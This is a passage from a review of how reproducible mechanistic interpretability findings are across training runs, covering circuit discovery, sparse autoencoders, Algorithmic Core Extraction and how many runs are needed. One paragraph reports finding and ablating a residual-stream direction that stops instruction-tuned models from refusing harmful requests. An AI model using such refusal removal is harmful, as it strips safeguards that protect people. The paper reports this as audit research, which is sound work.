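Even a reliable difference between two circuits may not reflect a difference in how the network works. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using the task of continuing repeated sequences of unrelated words, such as predicting D after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they appear in Pythia's training text, and added a control condition that sampled from all the bands. They ran ACDC three times for each model and condition, with newly drawn words each time, which gave 75 circuits.

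Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, and this difference was statistically reliable in all five models. Circuits for rare words were also usually larger. A researcher could easily conclude that the models have separate circuits for rare and common words.

Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges found in all five conditions, which they call the universal core, and added the edges found in only one band. They measured how much these band-specific edges improved accuracy on their own band and on the others. In Pythia-1.4B, accuracy rose by 0.756 on the same band and by 0.733 on the others, so 97% of the benefit transferred.

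| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Share of the differences between bands that also appears within a band | Share of the benefit that transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 85% | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 91% | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 97% | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 96% | 97% |

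(The fourth column follows from the two overlaps by the calculation above, if the circuits are equally large.)

The paper calls this mismatch phantom specialisation, because the circuits look specialised but their differences do not correspond to different computations. Redundancy in the network can produce it. Suppose edges P and Q carry the same signal and either one is enough. If removing P moves the predictions by slightly less than the threshold, ACDC drops P and then has to keep Q. With other prompts, removing P may have an effect slightly above the threshold, so ACDC keeps P and can drop Q, even though the network has not changed.

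Repeated extractions from one band support this explanation. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21 to 27% of edges appeared in all three extractions, but a circuit from one extraction did as well on another extraction's test sequences as on its own. In every model except the smallest, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the universal core lacked. Keeping only edges that recur in most extractions is therefore a simple way to reduce the noise.

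The band-specific edges helped slightly more on their own band, by 0.016 to 0.029. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this advantage to their ablation method, because it was much smaller when they replaced activations with zero. This is weak evidence about the larger models, because they barely worked under zero ablation. When they used average activations, the advantage was not statistically significant, but the share of the benefit that transferred in Pythia-1.4B fell to 66%. A small degree of real specialisation remains possible.

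The tests can detect larger differences. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers either to copy an answer from the prompt or to recall a memorised one, depending on a cue. In six of these models, direct ablations had confirmed that copying and recall relied on different components, and the tests found differences in both structure and function.

In the paper, circuits that ACDC and EAP-IG found under the same conditions overlapped by only 0.28 to 0.60. At equal size, the EAP-IG circuit for Pythia-1.4B got 2% of questions right, while ACDC's got 88%. If two teams studied different seeds with different methods, much of their disagreement could come from the methods.

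The results also depend on how researchers test a circuit. Many keep every outgoing connection of each selected component, including those the discovery method rejected. Doing so raised the universal core's accuracy by 0.22 in the smallest model and 0.85 in the largest. Two circuits can therefore seem equally good because the test has restored most of the connections they lack.

The transfer test is harder to apply to different seeds, since an edge in one network has no fixed counterpart in another.

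### Do sparse autoencoders find the same features twice?

A sparse autoencoder is itself trained, so its features can change with its seed even if the network being studied stays the same. Paulo and Belrose measured their 30% overlap between seeds with autoencoders of 131,000 features, trained on one block of neurons in Llama 3 8B. They found similar seed dependence across three language models, two datasets and several autoencoder designs. Autoencoders with ReLU and a penalty on total activation were more stable than the newer TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each input.

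A researcher might train one autoencoder on each of two networks and find that 30% of the features match. Without a second autoencoder trained on at least one of the same networks for comparison, that figure is not evidence that the networks differ.

The match rate also depends on how long the autoencoders train. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) counts a feature as matched if the other autoencoder has a feature whose cosine similarity to it is above 0.9. Between seeds, the share of matched features rose with training to 19.8% after 200 million activations. With a smaller dictionary of 2,048 features, it reached 30.7% after 101 million. When autoencoders trained repeatedly on only 12,288 activations, fewer than 1% of features matched.

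By contrast, the match rate between two autoencoders that started from the same dictionary and differed only in the order of their data fell to 30.0% during training. A high match rate after little training may therefore be left over from a shared start, as it may have been for McCann's dictionaries.

Some of the missing features may represent the same information in different coordinates. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature is to reappear in an independently trained autoencoder. The stable features carried most of what the autoencoder needed to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text and contributed little. They did not recur individually, but together they occupied similar low-dimensional subspaces across seeds.

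If two autoencoders describe the same plane with pairs of directions rotated 45 degrees from each other, the best cosine similarity between their features is 0.71, so none passes a cut-off of 0.9. This mismatch is like gauge freedom, but it comes from the autoencoders rather than the network. Comparing the subspaces that the features span would remove it, but that comparison needs a baseline too, because two random 100-dimensional subspaces of a 512-dimensional space overlap by about 20% on average.

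### Do weight decompositions agree better?

Weight decomposition splits the network's weights instead of its activations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applies a method to a four-layer language model that writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each with one input direction and one output direction. Training pushes the pieces to add up to the original weights and each piece to be needed on few inputs. It also requires that removing any combination of the unneeded pieces leaves the output almost unchanged. This last condition is stricter than the tests that most circuits face, so it might leave less room for arbitrary choices.

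The evidence on how much the seed matters is mixed. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) report in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* that full decompositions of this model from different seeds had an average best-match cosine similarity of 0.51 for the reading directions and 0.48 for the writing directions. These averages are well above what unrelated directions would give in a space of hundreds of dimensions. But they could result from half of the pieces matching perfectly and half barely matching, or from every piece matching moderately.

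Vigouroux and Sharkey's version decomposes only the weights that matter for chosen inputs and leaves the rest in one large piece. They ran it twice, with different seeds, on the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". The two results agreed strongly, especially on the reading directions. They also ran it on each prompt separately. Of the 77 pieces from the joint decomposition, 69 had a strong match in one or both of the separate results.

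This is encouraging, but it covers two decompositions of one network on two memorised phrases. Redundancy is also a concern here, because if two mechanisms do the same job, the method may keep one and leave the other in the large piece. Vigouroux and Sharkey acknowledge that the question is unsettled.

### When many explanations pass the same tests

Better estimates would not remove all the disagreement, because several incompatible explanations may pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call this non-identifiability. They studied networks small enough that they could check every possible circuit.

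One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Of all its possible circuits, 85 computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. The researchers looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and found an average of 536 consistent readings per circuit. Some of the 85 may consist of a smaller circuit plus harmless extra parts, so the number of distinct circuits could be lower.

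They also did the reverse, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". If both inputs are 1, the first algorithm produces intermediate values of 1 and 0, and the second produces 0 and 0. The researchers searched for neurons whose activations could stand for these values. They tested each candidate by changing a value in the algorithm, making the matching change in the neurons, and checking whether the outputs still agreed. They found 159 assignments of neurons to values that passed every time, including some for each algorithm. This is possible because the researcher chooses which neurons stand for a value and which of their activations count as 0 or 1.

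When the search was repeated with other seeds, gates and layer widths, no network had exactly one circuit reading. The median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the readings to one.

These networks are far smaller than any language model, and the researchers acknowledge that larger ones may behave differently. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a bigger network trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. They add that uniqueness may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control one network, since any explanation that lets them do that is enough.

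The possibility that several explanations pass the same tests matters more when comparing networks than when explaining one. Suppose two recipes for XOR both pass the tests in network A and in network B. A researcher who stops at the first success might report one recipe for A and the other for B, and conclude that the seeds led to different algorithms, when only the order of the search differed. To support that conclusion, the researcher needs an explanation that passes in A and fails in B, after a search of B thorough enough to have found it.

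Claims that two runs agree have the same weakness. If most plausible algorithms pass the tests in most networks, finding the same algorithm in two networks is weak evidence that both use it. Researchers can address both problems by testing a fixed list of rival explanations on every network and reporting which ones fail.

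## How can shared structure be extracted from a set of trained networks?

Testing a fixed list of explanations on every network works only if the right explanation is on the list. Another approach is to extract the small part of each network's activations that a task depends on and compare these parts across networks. Schiffman does this with Algorithmic Core Extraction (ACE), applied to small transformers trained from different seeds and to six published language models.

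### How Algorithmic Core Extraction works

A direction in a layer's activations matters to a task only if the activations vary along it and the output responds to it. Suppose activations vary by 10 along direction A, by 1 along B and by 0 along C, and moving one unit along each changes the output by 0, 2 and 5 respectively. The products are 0, 2 and 0, so only the variation along B affects the output. Principal component analysis (PCA), which orders directions by how much the activations vary, would rank A first, and ordering by the output's sensitivity would rank C first.

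ACE applies the same idea to all directions at once:

1. Run *N* inputs through the network, record the *D* activations at one layer and subtract their average. The results are the rows of a matrix *H*.
2. For each input, compute the Jacobian, a table of how fast each of *K* task outputs changes with each activation. Stack these tables into a matrix *J* with *NK* rows and *D* columns.
3. Multiply to get *HJ*ᵀ. Each entry estimates how much one input's departure from the average activation would change one output on another input.
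4. Take the singular value decomposition *HJ*ᵀ = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, which splits the matrix into separate patterns ranked by strength. Keep the *r* strongest columns of *U*, written *U*ᵣ.
5. Compute *H*ᵀ*U*ᵣ, which converts these patterns into *r* directions in the layer. The space they span is the algorithmic core.
6. Test the core by ablation. It is sufficient if the network still performs the task with only the core, and necessary if performance falls to about chance without it.
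7. Write the activations in core coordinates *z* and fit a linear operator *A*, for example one that predicts the next state from the current one, *z*(*t* + 1) ≈ *A* *z*(*t*).

An eigenvalue of *A* is the factor by which *A* scales a vector that it does not rotate, and a pair of complex eigenvalues means that *A* rotates a plane. If another network stores the same states as *Mz*, its operator is *MAM*⁻¹, which has different entries but the same eigenvalues. Researchers can therefore compare eigenvalues between networks without aligning their coordinates.

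The idea comes from control theory. In a linear system, we can drop any internal state that the input cannot reach or that does not affect the output. The smallest system that remains is unique up to a change of coordinates. No such theorem covers transformers, so the evidence for a core comes from the ablations. The ablations are weaker evidence where Schiffman also used them to choose *r*, as in the modular addition and indirect object experiments, because that choice helps the core pass them. For indirect objects, fresh prompts provide a separate check.

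### Three networks trained on a Markov chain

Schiffman trained three one-layer transformers with 64-dimensional hidden states, each from a different seed, on a Markov chain, a random sequence in which the next item depends only on the current one. The chain had four states arranged in a ring. At each step, it stayed where it was with probability 0.75 and moved to the next state with probability 0.25. The transformers predicted the next state with an accuracy of 0.748, close to the best possible 0.75, but their weights had a cosine similarity near zero.

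ACE found a three-dimensional core in each network. Keeping only the core left accuracy at 0.748, while removing it lowered accuracy to between 0.24 and 0.26, about the 0.25 expected from guessing. The comparisons between networks are easier to judge next to what we would expect even if the networks had little in common beyond predicting well:

| Measure | Trained networks | Expected anyway |
|---|---|---|
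| Dimensions of the core | 3 | 3 |
| Overlap between two cores (1 if identical) | 0.027 to 0.031 | 0.047 on average for random three-dimensional subspaces |
| Canonical correlations between two cores | 0.999, 0.999 and 0.93 to 0.96 | 1, 1 and 1 |
| Eigenvalues of the fitted operator | 0.75 ± 0.25*i* and 0.48 to 0.51 | 0.75 ± 0.25*i* and 0.50 |

The overlap is low because each run can place its core anywhere in the 64 dimensions. CCA, which ignores differences in coordinates, gives an average correlation of about 0.98 (the paper rounds this to 0.99). Schiffman concludes that the networks encode the same dynamics in different coordinates.

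The task forces nearly all of this agreement. A network that predicts well must give the four states different output probabilities. Suppose it stores the states as four vectors *c*₁ to *c*₄, shifted so that they sum to zero. The vectors then span at most three dimensions, and matching the chain's probabilities through a linear readout requires all three. Any two such sets of vectors differ only by an invertible linear map, so CCA gives 1.

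The eigenvalues follow too. If the chain is in state 1, the average next vector is 0.75*c*₁ + 0.25*c*₂. The fitted operator must therefore be

*A* = 0.75*I* + 0.25*S*,

where *I* is the identity and *S* moves each vector to the next, with *c*₄ going to *c*₁. Applying *S* four times returns every vector to itself, so its eigenvalues are fourth roots of 1. The root 1 itself drops out because the vectors add up to zero, leaving *i*, −*i* and −1. The eigenvalues of *A* are therefore 0.75 + 0.25*i*, 0.75 − 0.25*i* and 0.5, whatever the four vectors are, as long as they span three dimensions. The chain that generated the data determines them, not anything the network computes.

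Schiffman also trained 12 networks on the same chain and compared their cores with controls. The first two canonical correlations were fairly high even for random three-dimensional subspaces (0.89 and 0.65) and for cores from untrained networks (0.90 and 0.79). Only the third distinguished trained cores (0.95) from untrained networks (0.45) and random subspaces (0.16). Average CCA is therefore a poor summary here, because its baseline is well above zero. The controls show that ACE finds the right three directions, as PCA also does on this task, but they don't show that the trained networks agree for any reason beyond making the same predictions.

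A better control would be a lookup table that gives each state a random vector, with a linear readout fitted to the correct probabilities. By the argument above, a core extracted from this table will have three dimensions, correlate almost perfectly with the transformers' cores and yield the same eigenvalues. Agreement between transformers is therefore evidence about their algorithm only if it exceeds their agreement with the table.

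A stronger test would use a task with two known solutions. For example, a network could decide whether a sequence contains an odd number of 1s by flipping a switch at each 1 or by counting the 1s. A method that recovers algorithms should return different operators for the two solutions.

### Modular addition: the same kind of operator, different rotations

The task constrains the network's solution less in modular addition. Schiffman trained three two-layer transformers to add modulo 53. He averaged the core activations for each answer *c* and fitted a linear map from each average to the average for *c* + 1. Before grokking, the map's eigenvalues were scattered inside the unit circle. At grokking, around epoch 800, they moved onto the circle, so the map rotated the activations without shrinking them. The core also became necessary and sufficient for the task at this point.

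In a core of about 15 dimensions, a linear map generally cannot send each of 53 arbitrary points to the next, so the rotations show that the networks arranged the answers in a special way. The particular rotations differed between runs, as we would expect from indexing variation. ACE found them without assuming circles in advance, although the researcher still had to choose "add 1" as the step to fit.

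With weight decay on, the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to about 50 by epoch 20,000. When Schiffman switched weight decay off shortly after grokking, they stayed compact. As the cores grew, the number of dimensions needed to perform the task hardly changed, but the number he had to remove to break it rose, which suggests the networks had built up redundant copies of the computation. Two runs analysed at different times after grokking could therefore seem to have very different circuits. Comparing runs soon after grokking, or matching them by time since grokking, would avoid this.

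The operator becomes less informative as the core grows. Once a core has 52 dimensions, almost any 53 points with an average of zero have a linear operator that takes each point to the next, and that operator contains all 26 possible rotations. Schiffman reports that the number of rotations approached 26 by the end of training. He counted them from fits that held out no transitions, so arbitrary answer codes might have given nearly the same count. The ablations are better evidence of redundancy because they do not depend on the fit.

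### One axis for subject–verb agreement in six language models

The six language models are GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large, LLaMA-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 9B and Qwen2.5 32B. They differ in size, and most also differ in design and training data. Schiffman gave them 1,200 prompts such as "The key to the cabinets", in which a distracting noun differs in number from the subject. The task output was the score of "are" and "were" minus the score of "is" and "was".

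In every model, one direction in a late layer dominated the core. Performance is the probability that a plural prompt gets a higher plural score than a singular prompt does, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The ranges below cover the six models.

| Intervention | Performance |
|---|---|
| None | 0.81 to 0.93 |
| Keep only the core direction | 0.92 to 1.00 |
| Remove the core direction | 0.10 to 0.24 |
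| Reflect the activations along it | 0.02 to 0.09 |

Removing the direction made the models prefer the wrong verb, so some information about number remained. It probably came from the distracting noun, which always had the opposite number in these prompts. Reflecting the activations while a model generated text produced errors such as "all men is created equal". The errors also affected "has" and "have", which were not in the score used to find the direction, so the core seems to represent grammatical number more generally, not just for four particular verbs.

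To compare the models, Schiffman recorded where each prompt fell along each model's direction. These positions correlated at 0.92 to 0.97 among the GPT-2 models and at 0.62 to 0.94 between families. Some correlation is inevitable, because any two models that choose the right verb must separate singular from plural subjects. But the task alone would not explain why the correlations stayed positive after he removed the effects of the subject's number and the distracting noun's number.

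The core was late in all three models, in layer 11 of 12 in GPT-2 Small and in the last layer of GPT-2 Large and Gemma-2. Any model that chooses between singular and plural verbs needs some direction just before the output that favours one over the other, so a shared axis there is weak evidence that the models compute the subject's number in the same way.

### Two linked cores for indirect object identification

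Schiffman used indirect object identification to study an earlier part of the computation. The prompts in each pair differed only in which of two names was repeated, so the right answer was "Mary" for one and "John" for the other. A core of 7 to 21 dimensions at the final token was sufficient, and reflecting it reversed the model's answer. But removing it left performance between 0.80 and 1.00, so the models could get the name to the output in other ways.

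He then extracted one core at the repeated name and another at the final token. Together they had 16 to 143 dimensions, depending on the model. On new sentences with new names, keeping only the two cores preserved the behaviour, and reflecting either one reversed the answer. Removing both lowered performance to between 0.53 and 0.69, so in some models a little of the computation happened outside them. The core at the repeated name was a quarter of the way through LLaMA-3.1 but halfway through GPT-2 Small.

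A linear operator predicts the final-token core from the repeated-name core. To test it, Schiffman replaced the repeated-name core of one prompt with that of its partner and measured how the final-token core changed. Each model's own operator explained 61 to 87% of this change. He then translated each model's operator into the other models' coordinates, using maps fitted to half of the prompt pairs, and tested it on the other half. Across all 30 ordered pairs of models, the translated operator explained 60% of the change on average, compared with 77% for the model's own operator and about 0% when he shuffled the prompts used to fit the maps.

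This is the paper's best evidence for shared structure, because it concerns the relation between two sites inside the network and not just the output. It is weaker evidence that the models take the same steps between those sites. If each model stores the same facts about a prompt, such as which name is repeated, as linear codes at both sites, then translating the operator means re-expressing these codes in the other model's coordinates. The translation would work even if one model moved the information with two attention heads and the other with ten.

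The agreement goes beyond the answer. For the single core at the final token, Schiffman removed everything that the task variables and sentence templates could predict. The canonical correlations between models were still 0.65, 0.58 and 0.52, compared with 0.29, 0.25 and 0.23 when he shuffled the prompts. The Markov experiment needs this kind of control.

The main experiments on Markov chains and modular addition used three seeds each, and the language-model experiments used one published copy of each model. The language models agree despite their many differences, which makes it more likely that a new seed of GPT-2 Small would have the same cores, but these data are not enough to estimate how often a seed would lack them.

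### Comparing interpretations that nobody has written down

ACE still requires someone to work out what the core computes. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, study how to tell whether two networks share an interpretation, meaning a high-level description of their algorithm, without first stating that interpretation. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if the same networks implement both.

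Their test, called congruity, creates variants of each network by changing components that do not affect its behaviour on the task, so each variant should have the same interpretation as the original. They then check whether the original's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. To measure closeness, they map each set of activations onto the other with a linear map that cannot lengthen any vector, and use the worse of the two fits.

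If the two networks share an interpretation, each should be closer to its own variant only about half the time. Let *q*₁ and *q*₂ be the shares of comparisons in which networks 1 and 2 are closer to their own variants. The score is

1 − |*q*₁ + *q*₂ − 1|.

The score is 1 if both shares are 0.5, 0.5 if both are 0.75, and 0 if both are 1. A weakness of the formula is that the score is also 1 if *q*₁ is 1 and *q*₂ is 0. This could happen if changing the unimportant parts of network 2 alters its activations far more than changing those of network 1 does. Reporting the two shares separately would reveal such cases.

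Sun and Toneva calibrated the test on transformers whose programs they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs for it, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by comparing or counting, and generated 100 transformers of varying size to implement each one. Scores were high between networks with the same program, averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs, and averaged only 0.01 between sorting programs and the other two. The score thus reflected how similar the programs were.

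They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect object identification, for which earlier work had found different circuits in the two families. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. The low score between families is consistent with different algorithms, but the families also differ in training data and position encoding, either of which could make their activations hard to map onto each other. The GPT-2 variants came from changing attention heads in one trained network, so they varied less than the 100 separately generated transformers in the calibration.

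The same problem would affect comparing networks trained from different seeds. Two addition networks that rotate at different frequencies have uncorrelated activations, so congruity would probably score them as different even though they use the same method. The researcher would have to relabel the numbers first, or include relabelled networks among the variants.

Sun and Toneva also prove that the allowed variants must be restricted in some way. If we can match the internal variables of two networks in any way, then any two networks with the same outputs and at least one unused variable count as equivalent. A single real number can encode any list of real numbers, so one unused variable could hold a copy of everything in the other network. Researchers who claim that two networks are equivalent should therefore state which maps between them they allowed, just as researchers who claim that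 two networks differ should state which changes of coordinates they removed.

### Looking for what is specific to one network

After accounting for differences in coordinates, researchers can also ask what still distinguishes one run from another. Truong and Phan (2026, *Beyond Coordinate Gauge*) trained five networks from different seeds to recognise handwritten digits, and analysed each network as it was when it first reached neural collapse. In this late stage of training, the last-layer activations for each digit cluster tightly around one point, and the ten points spread out evenly. Networks in this state have nearly the same geometry, so few differences should remain.

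For each ordered pair of networks, a donor and a recipient, they fitted a Procrustes rotation between last-layer activations and used it to move the donor's output weights into the recipient's coordinates. They added several checks that other comparisons could borrow:

- They corrected the output biases for the difference in average activations, and confirmed that the moved weights reproduced the donor's scores on the donor's own activations almost exactly.
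- Activations occupied only about 50 of the 512 dimensions, which leaves the rotation undetermined in the rest. They randomised that part and found that it did not affect the scores.
- They used separate images to fit the rotation, to describe each donor and to test the descriptions.
- They found a leak in their own code, which had let test data influence a baseline, and reran the analysis after fixing it.

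On new images, the moved weights gave scores that differed from the recipient's own by about 13%, and the undetermined part of the rotation did not cause this gap. To test whether the gap was specific to the donor, Truong and Phan summarised each set of moved weights as a 10 × 10 table of average scores, with one row per true digit, and subtracted what the donors had in common for that recipient. They matched each table from the test images to the closest one from the earlier images. All 20 matches were correct, whereas guessing among four donors would get five right on average. Matching by accuracy on each digit worked no better than guessing.

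The reported *p*-value, 1/120 = 0.0083, is the smallest possible, because there are only 120 ways to reassign the donors' labels among five networks. A slight but consistent difference would give the same value as a large one. Before the baseline correction, the wrong donor's table was typically only about 0.006 further away than the right one, on a scale where identical tables are 0 apart and unrelated ones about 1. The networks therefore had very similar average scores, with small but stable differences.

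However, a stable difference need not be a difference in function. The earlier and test tables use the same fitted rotation, so a consistent error in that rotation would also identify the donor. For example, a rotation cannot undo stretching, and last-layer activations can differ by any invertible map without changing the output. Repeating the test with a more flexible linear map would show how much of the signature survives. Truong and Phan claim only that the signature is detectable, which they distinguish from being able to transplant it into another network or have it influence that network's later training.

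### A procedure for comparing runs

These methods suggest an order of work for testing what carries over from a circuit found in one network to other networks. This order assumes that the researcher has already analysed each network more than once to measure the noise in the method.

1. Align the activations using only the changes of coordinates that the layer allows. Fit the alignment on some inputs and score it on others, and check whether undetermined directions affect the result.
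2. Relabel. If the networks use different members of a known family, such as frequencies, fill in the blank separately for each network before comparing them.
3. Compare what remains with what the task forces. Useful baselines are an untrained network, a lookup table with the same outputs, and the agreement left after removing the task variables.
4. Confirm by intervening. Ablate the matched part in each network, then move a state or an operator from one network to the other and check that it has the predicted effect.

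Suppose two networks add on a dial with 53 places, A using only frequency 5 and B only frequency 12. No rotation aligns their activations. If we run A on relabelled numbers, replacing each *x* with 13*x*, its frequency becomes 5 × 13 = 65, which is the same as 12 on this dial, and a rotation should now work. (Real networks use several frequencies, so we would have to do this for one frequency at a time.)

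Ablating the circle at frequency 5 in A and the one at frequency 12 in B should then impair both networks. To test the transfer, we use 7 + 9, which becomes 38 + 11 in A's relabelled numbers because 13 × 7 = 91 and 13 × 9 = 117, which equal 38 and 11 modulo 53. We record A's core activations on 38 + 11, rotate them into B's coordinates and insert them while B computes 2 + 3. If B uses the same code, it should output 16 instead of 5.

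An inserted state could also change B's answer just by disrupting the network, so the test needs controls. Truong and Phan, who propose a similar transplant as their next experiment, recommend matching the size of the inserted change and adding sham transplants that disturb the network equally but carry nothing from the donor. In this example, a state taken from A without relabelling would make a good sham, because it is the same size as the relabelled state but should make B answer 16 no more often than chance.

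## What can one network show, and how many are needed?

Transplanting a state from one network into another takes two trained networks, and most circuit studies have only one. A careful study of one network can show how that network recalls a country's capital, but finding out how networks trained this way recall it in general takes a sample of training runs. Trott uses two terms from psychology for this distinction, calling research that describes one model idiographic and research that looks for general laws nomothetic.

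Questions about one trained network are easy to confuse with questions about training runs in general. Biderman and colleagues give an example from data attribution, which looks for the training examples most responsible for a model's behaviour. Some methods estimate what would happen if we shuffled the data and trained again, while others estimate how much each example influenced the model from the actual run. Examples seen late in training have more influence, so the last example in the actual run could matter a lot to that model but very little on average across reshuffled runs.

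### What experiments can certify about one network

An auditor deciding whether a particular model is safe to deploy is concerned with one network. *Same behavior, different mechanism* works out what a finite number of experiments can establish about it. For circuits, each experiment runs the network on one prompt, replaces the outputs of a chosen set of attention heads with their outputs on a second prompt, and checks whether the network now gives the second prompt's answer. The set's success rate is the probability that this works for a random pair of prompts. A typical claim is that some set of at most three heads has a success rate above 0.9.

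The paper defines a certificate as a rule that may stop after any experiment and assert the claim, with at most probability *α* of asserting it if it is false. This limit holds no matter how long the experiment runs or how the researcher chooses the next intervention. It does not hold for an ordinary 5% test, because a researcher who repeats the test after every prompt and stops at the first favourable result will assert false claims much more than 5% of the time.

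The paper also proves how many experiments a certificate needs. For a set with success rate *μ* and a threshold *τ*, the average number is at least

ln(1/*α*) / *D*, where *D* = *μ* ln(*μ*/*τ*) + (1 − *μ*) ln((1 − *μ*)/(1 − *τ*)).

*D* is the average evidence that one experiment gives against the rate being only *τ*. With *α* = 0.05 and a threshold of 0.9, a set that works 94% of the time needs at least 293 experiments, and one that works 90.5% of the time needs about 21,000. The usual practice of estimating the success rate on a batch of prompts and comparing it with the threshold is much less reliable. When the true rate was half a percentage point below the threshold, it wrongly accepted the claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

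The researchers audited seven instruction-tuned language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters and certified 220 of 223 claims about their circuits. They also looked for a direction in the residual stream whose removal would stop a model from refusing harmful requests. In five models, 120 to 200 experiments were enough to certify such a direction. Removing it cut the refusal rate from between 65% and 91% to at most 1.4%. They counted a refusal only if a stock refusal phrase appeared in the first 12 tokens, so they may have missed some. For anyone deciding whether to release one of these five models, other training runs are irrelevant. The certificate applies only to the trained network that was tested, so it would be valid even if retraining always produced a different refusal mechanism, but it does not cover the developer's next model.

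### Arguments for studying only one

One network can also settle some general claims. A transformer that adds by rotation proves that training can produce such a circuit, and a recurrent network that tracks odd and even with two units refutes the claim that all such networks need three. But one network cannot prove or refute a claim about what usually happens.

One case can be good evidence if cases of that kind rarely differ. A chemist can measure the melting point of a pure metal on one sample because long experience shows that samples hardly vary. The same reasoning justifies generalising from one network only when researchers already know that the property in question is stable across runs. Some properties are more stable than others. Across the Pythia seeds, for example, the timing of 1-back heads was nearly constant, but their layer varied.

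A more practical objection is that most large models exist as a single run, and nobody will train them again to check a circuit. Trott accepts this and adds that the models researchers can obtain are not a representative sample of possible models, since most were built for particular commercial or research purposes. He answers that a question can be important even if it is hard to investigate, and that researchers can make progress with families such as Pythia and OLMo 2. Some studies need only part of what those families provide. For example, comparing where heads are in the finished models requires several seeds but no copies saved during training.

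This answer does not help someone who has found a circuit in a model that was trained only once. They can limit the claim to that model, which is often all they need. Otherwise, they can train small models of several sizes with the same recipe, using several seeds for each size, and check whether the circuit becomes more or less consistent across seeds as the models grow. Extrapolating that trend to the large model is still a guess, but a better one than assuming the large model is typical.

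Trott argues that even if automated circuit discovery let researchers analyse each new model, they would still need a theory of what makes two models similar to make sense of all the results. Automation also makes it easier to analyse many seeds, so it is at least as good a reason to study several runs as to study one.

Some sceptics doubt that general theories are possible, because training is too random. Biderman and colleagues respond that thermodynamics and genetics make useful statistical predictions about random processes. They also mention the "Bender Rule", a rule that papers on language processing should name the languages they studied, because many drew conclusions about language in general from English alone. Circuit papers could adopt a similar rule and state the model, training recipe and number of runs next to each general claim.

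### How many runs are enough?

Suppose a share *p* of the runs in a population contain a circuit. The probability that *n* independent runs all contain it is *pⁿ*. If we find the circuit in all *n*, the 95% lower bound on its share is the value of *p* for which that result had only a 5% chance:

*p* = 0.05^(1/*n*).

The same sample may also miss a different mechanism. If that mechanism occurs in 10% of runs, the probability that none of *n* runs has it is 0.9ⁿ.

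| Runs, all with the circuit | Lower bound on the circuit's share | Chance of missing a mechanism present in 10% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 90% |
| 5 | 0.55 | 59% |
| 9 | 0.72 | 39% |
| 20 | 0.86 | 12% |
| 50 | 0.94 | 0.5% |

Nanda and colleagues found rotation in all five of their main transformers, so their sample alone shows only that more than half of such runs would add that way (a lower bound of 0.55). The nine Pythia seeds can raise the bound to at most 0.72, and reaching 0.95 takes 59 runs, all containing the circuit. If only four runs out of five contain it, the bound falls from 0.55 to 0.34.

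The bounds assume that the researcher wrote down the description of the circuit before looking at the runs. Usually the description comes from the first network, so that network can't count as a test of it. Finding the circuit in that network and four others therefore gives a bound of 0.47, instead of the 0.55 that five tests would give. The method of analysis can also report a circuit that is not there. If it does so in 20% of the networks that lack the circuit, finding the circuit in five out of five independent runs shows only that at least 44% of runs have it.

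The formula for certificates also applies to training runs, with each run taking the place of an experiment. If 95% of runs contain a circuit, certifying that more than half do takes at least six runs on average, and certifying that more than 90% do takes at least 179. It is therefore feasible to certify that most runs share a circuit for small language models, but certifying that nearly all do is realistic only for networks that train in minutes.

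Larger samples of networks are also more likely to include rare solutions. Of the 30 equally accurate recurrent networks in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, only one needed a four-unit circuit. The researchers tested every set of units on all 512 combinations of inputs, so sampling noise in the test inputs cannot explain the exception. If one run in 30 has a four-unit circuit, a study of five networks has an 84% chance of missing it. Even with 30 runs, the 95% interval for the share of runs with this circuit is 0.1% to 17%.

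Estimating how common two solutions are takes more runs than showing that both exist. Yamaguti and Nakamura trained 20 networks, of which 7 switched rhythm in one way and 13 in another. The 95% interval for how often training produces the first solution is 15% to 59%, so we can't be confident about which is more common.

### When is a run not a new run?

The sample size is the number of independent runs, which is easy to overcount. Liao and Liang's most extreme condition had three seeds, which scored 0.10, 0.48 and 0.98 on 400 documents each. Treating the 1,200 measurements as independent gives an average of 0.52 with a standard error of 0.014. But measurements on the same network are not independent, because they all depend on how that network turned out, and the standard error calculated from the three seeds is about 0.25. Testing more documents would make each network's score more precise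 but would barely reduce the uncertainty about the next seed. Treating repeated measurements of one thing as measurements of separate things is a mistake ecologists call pseudoreplication.

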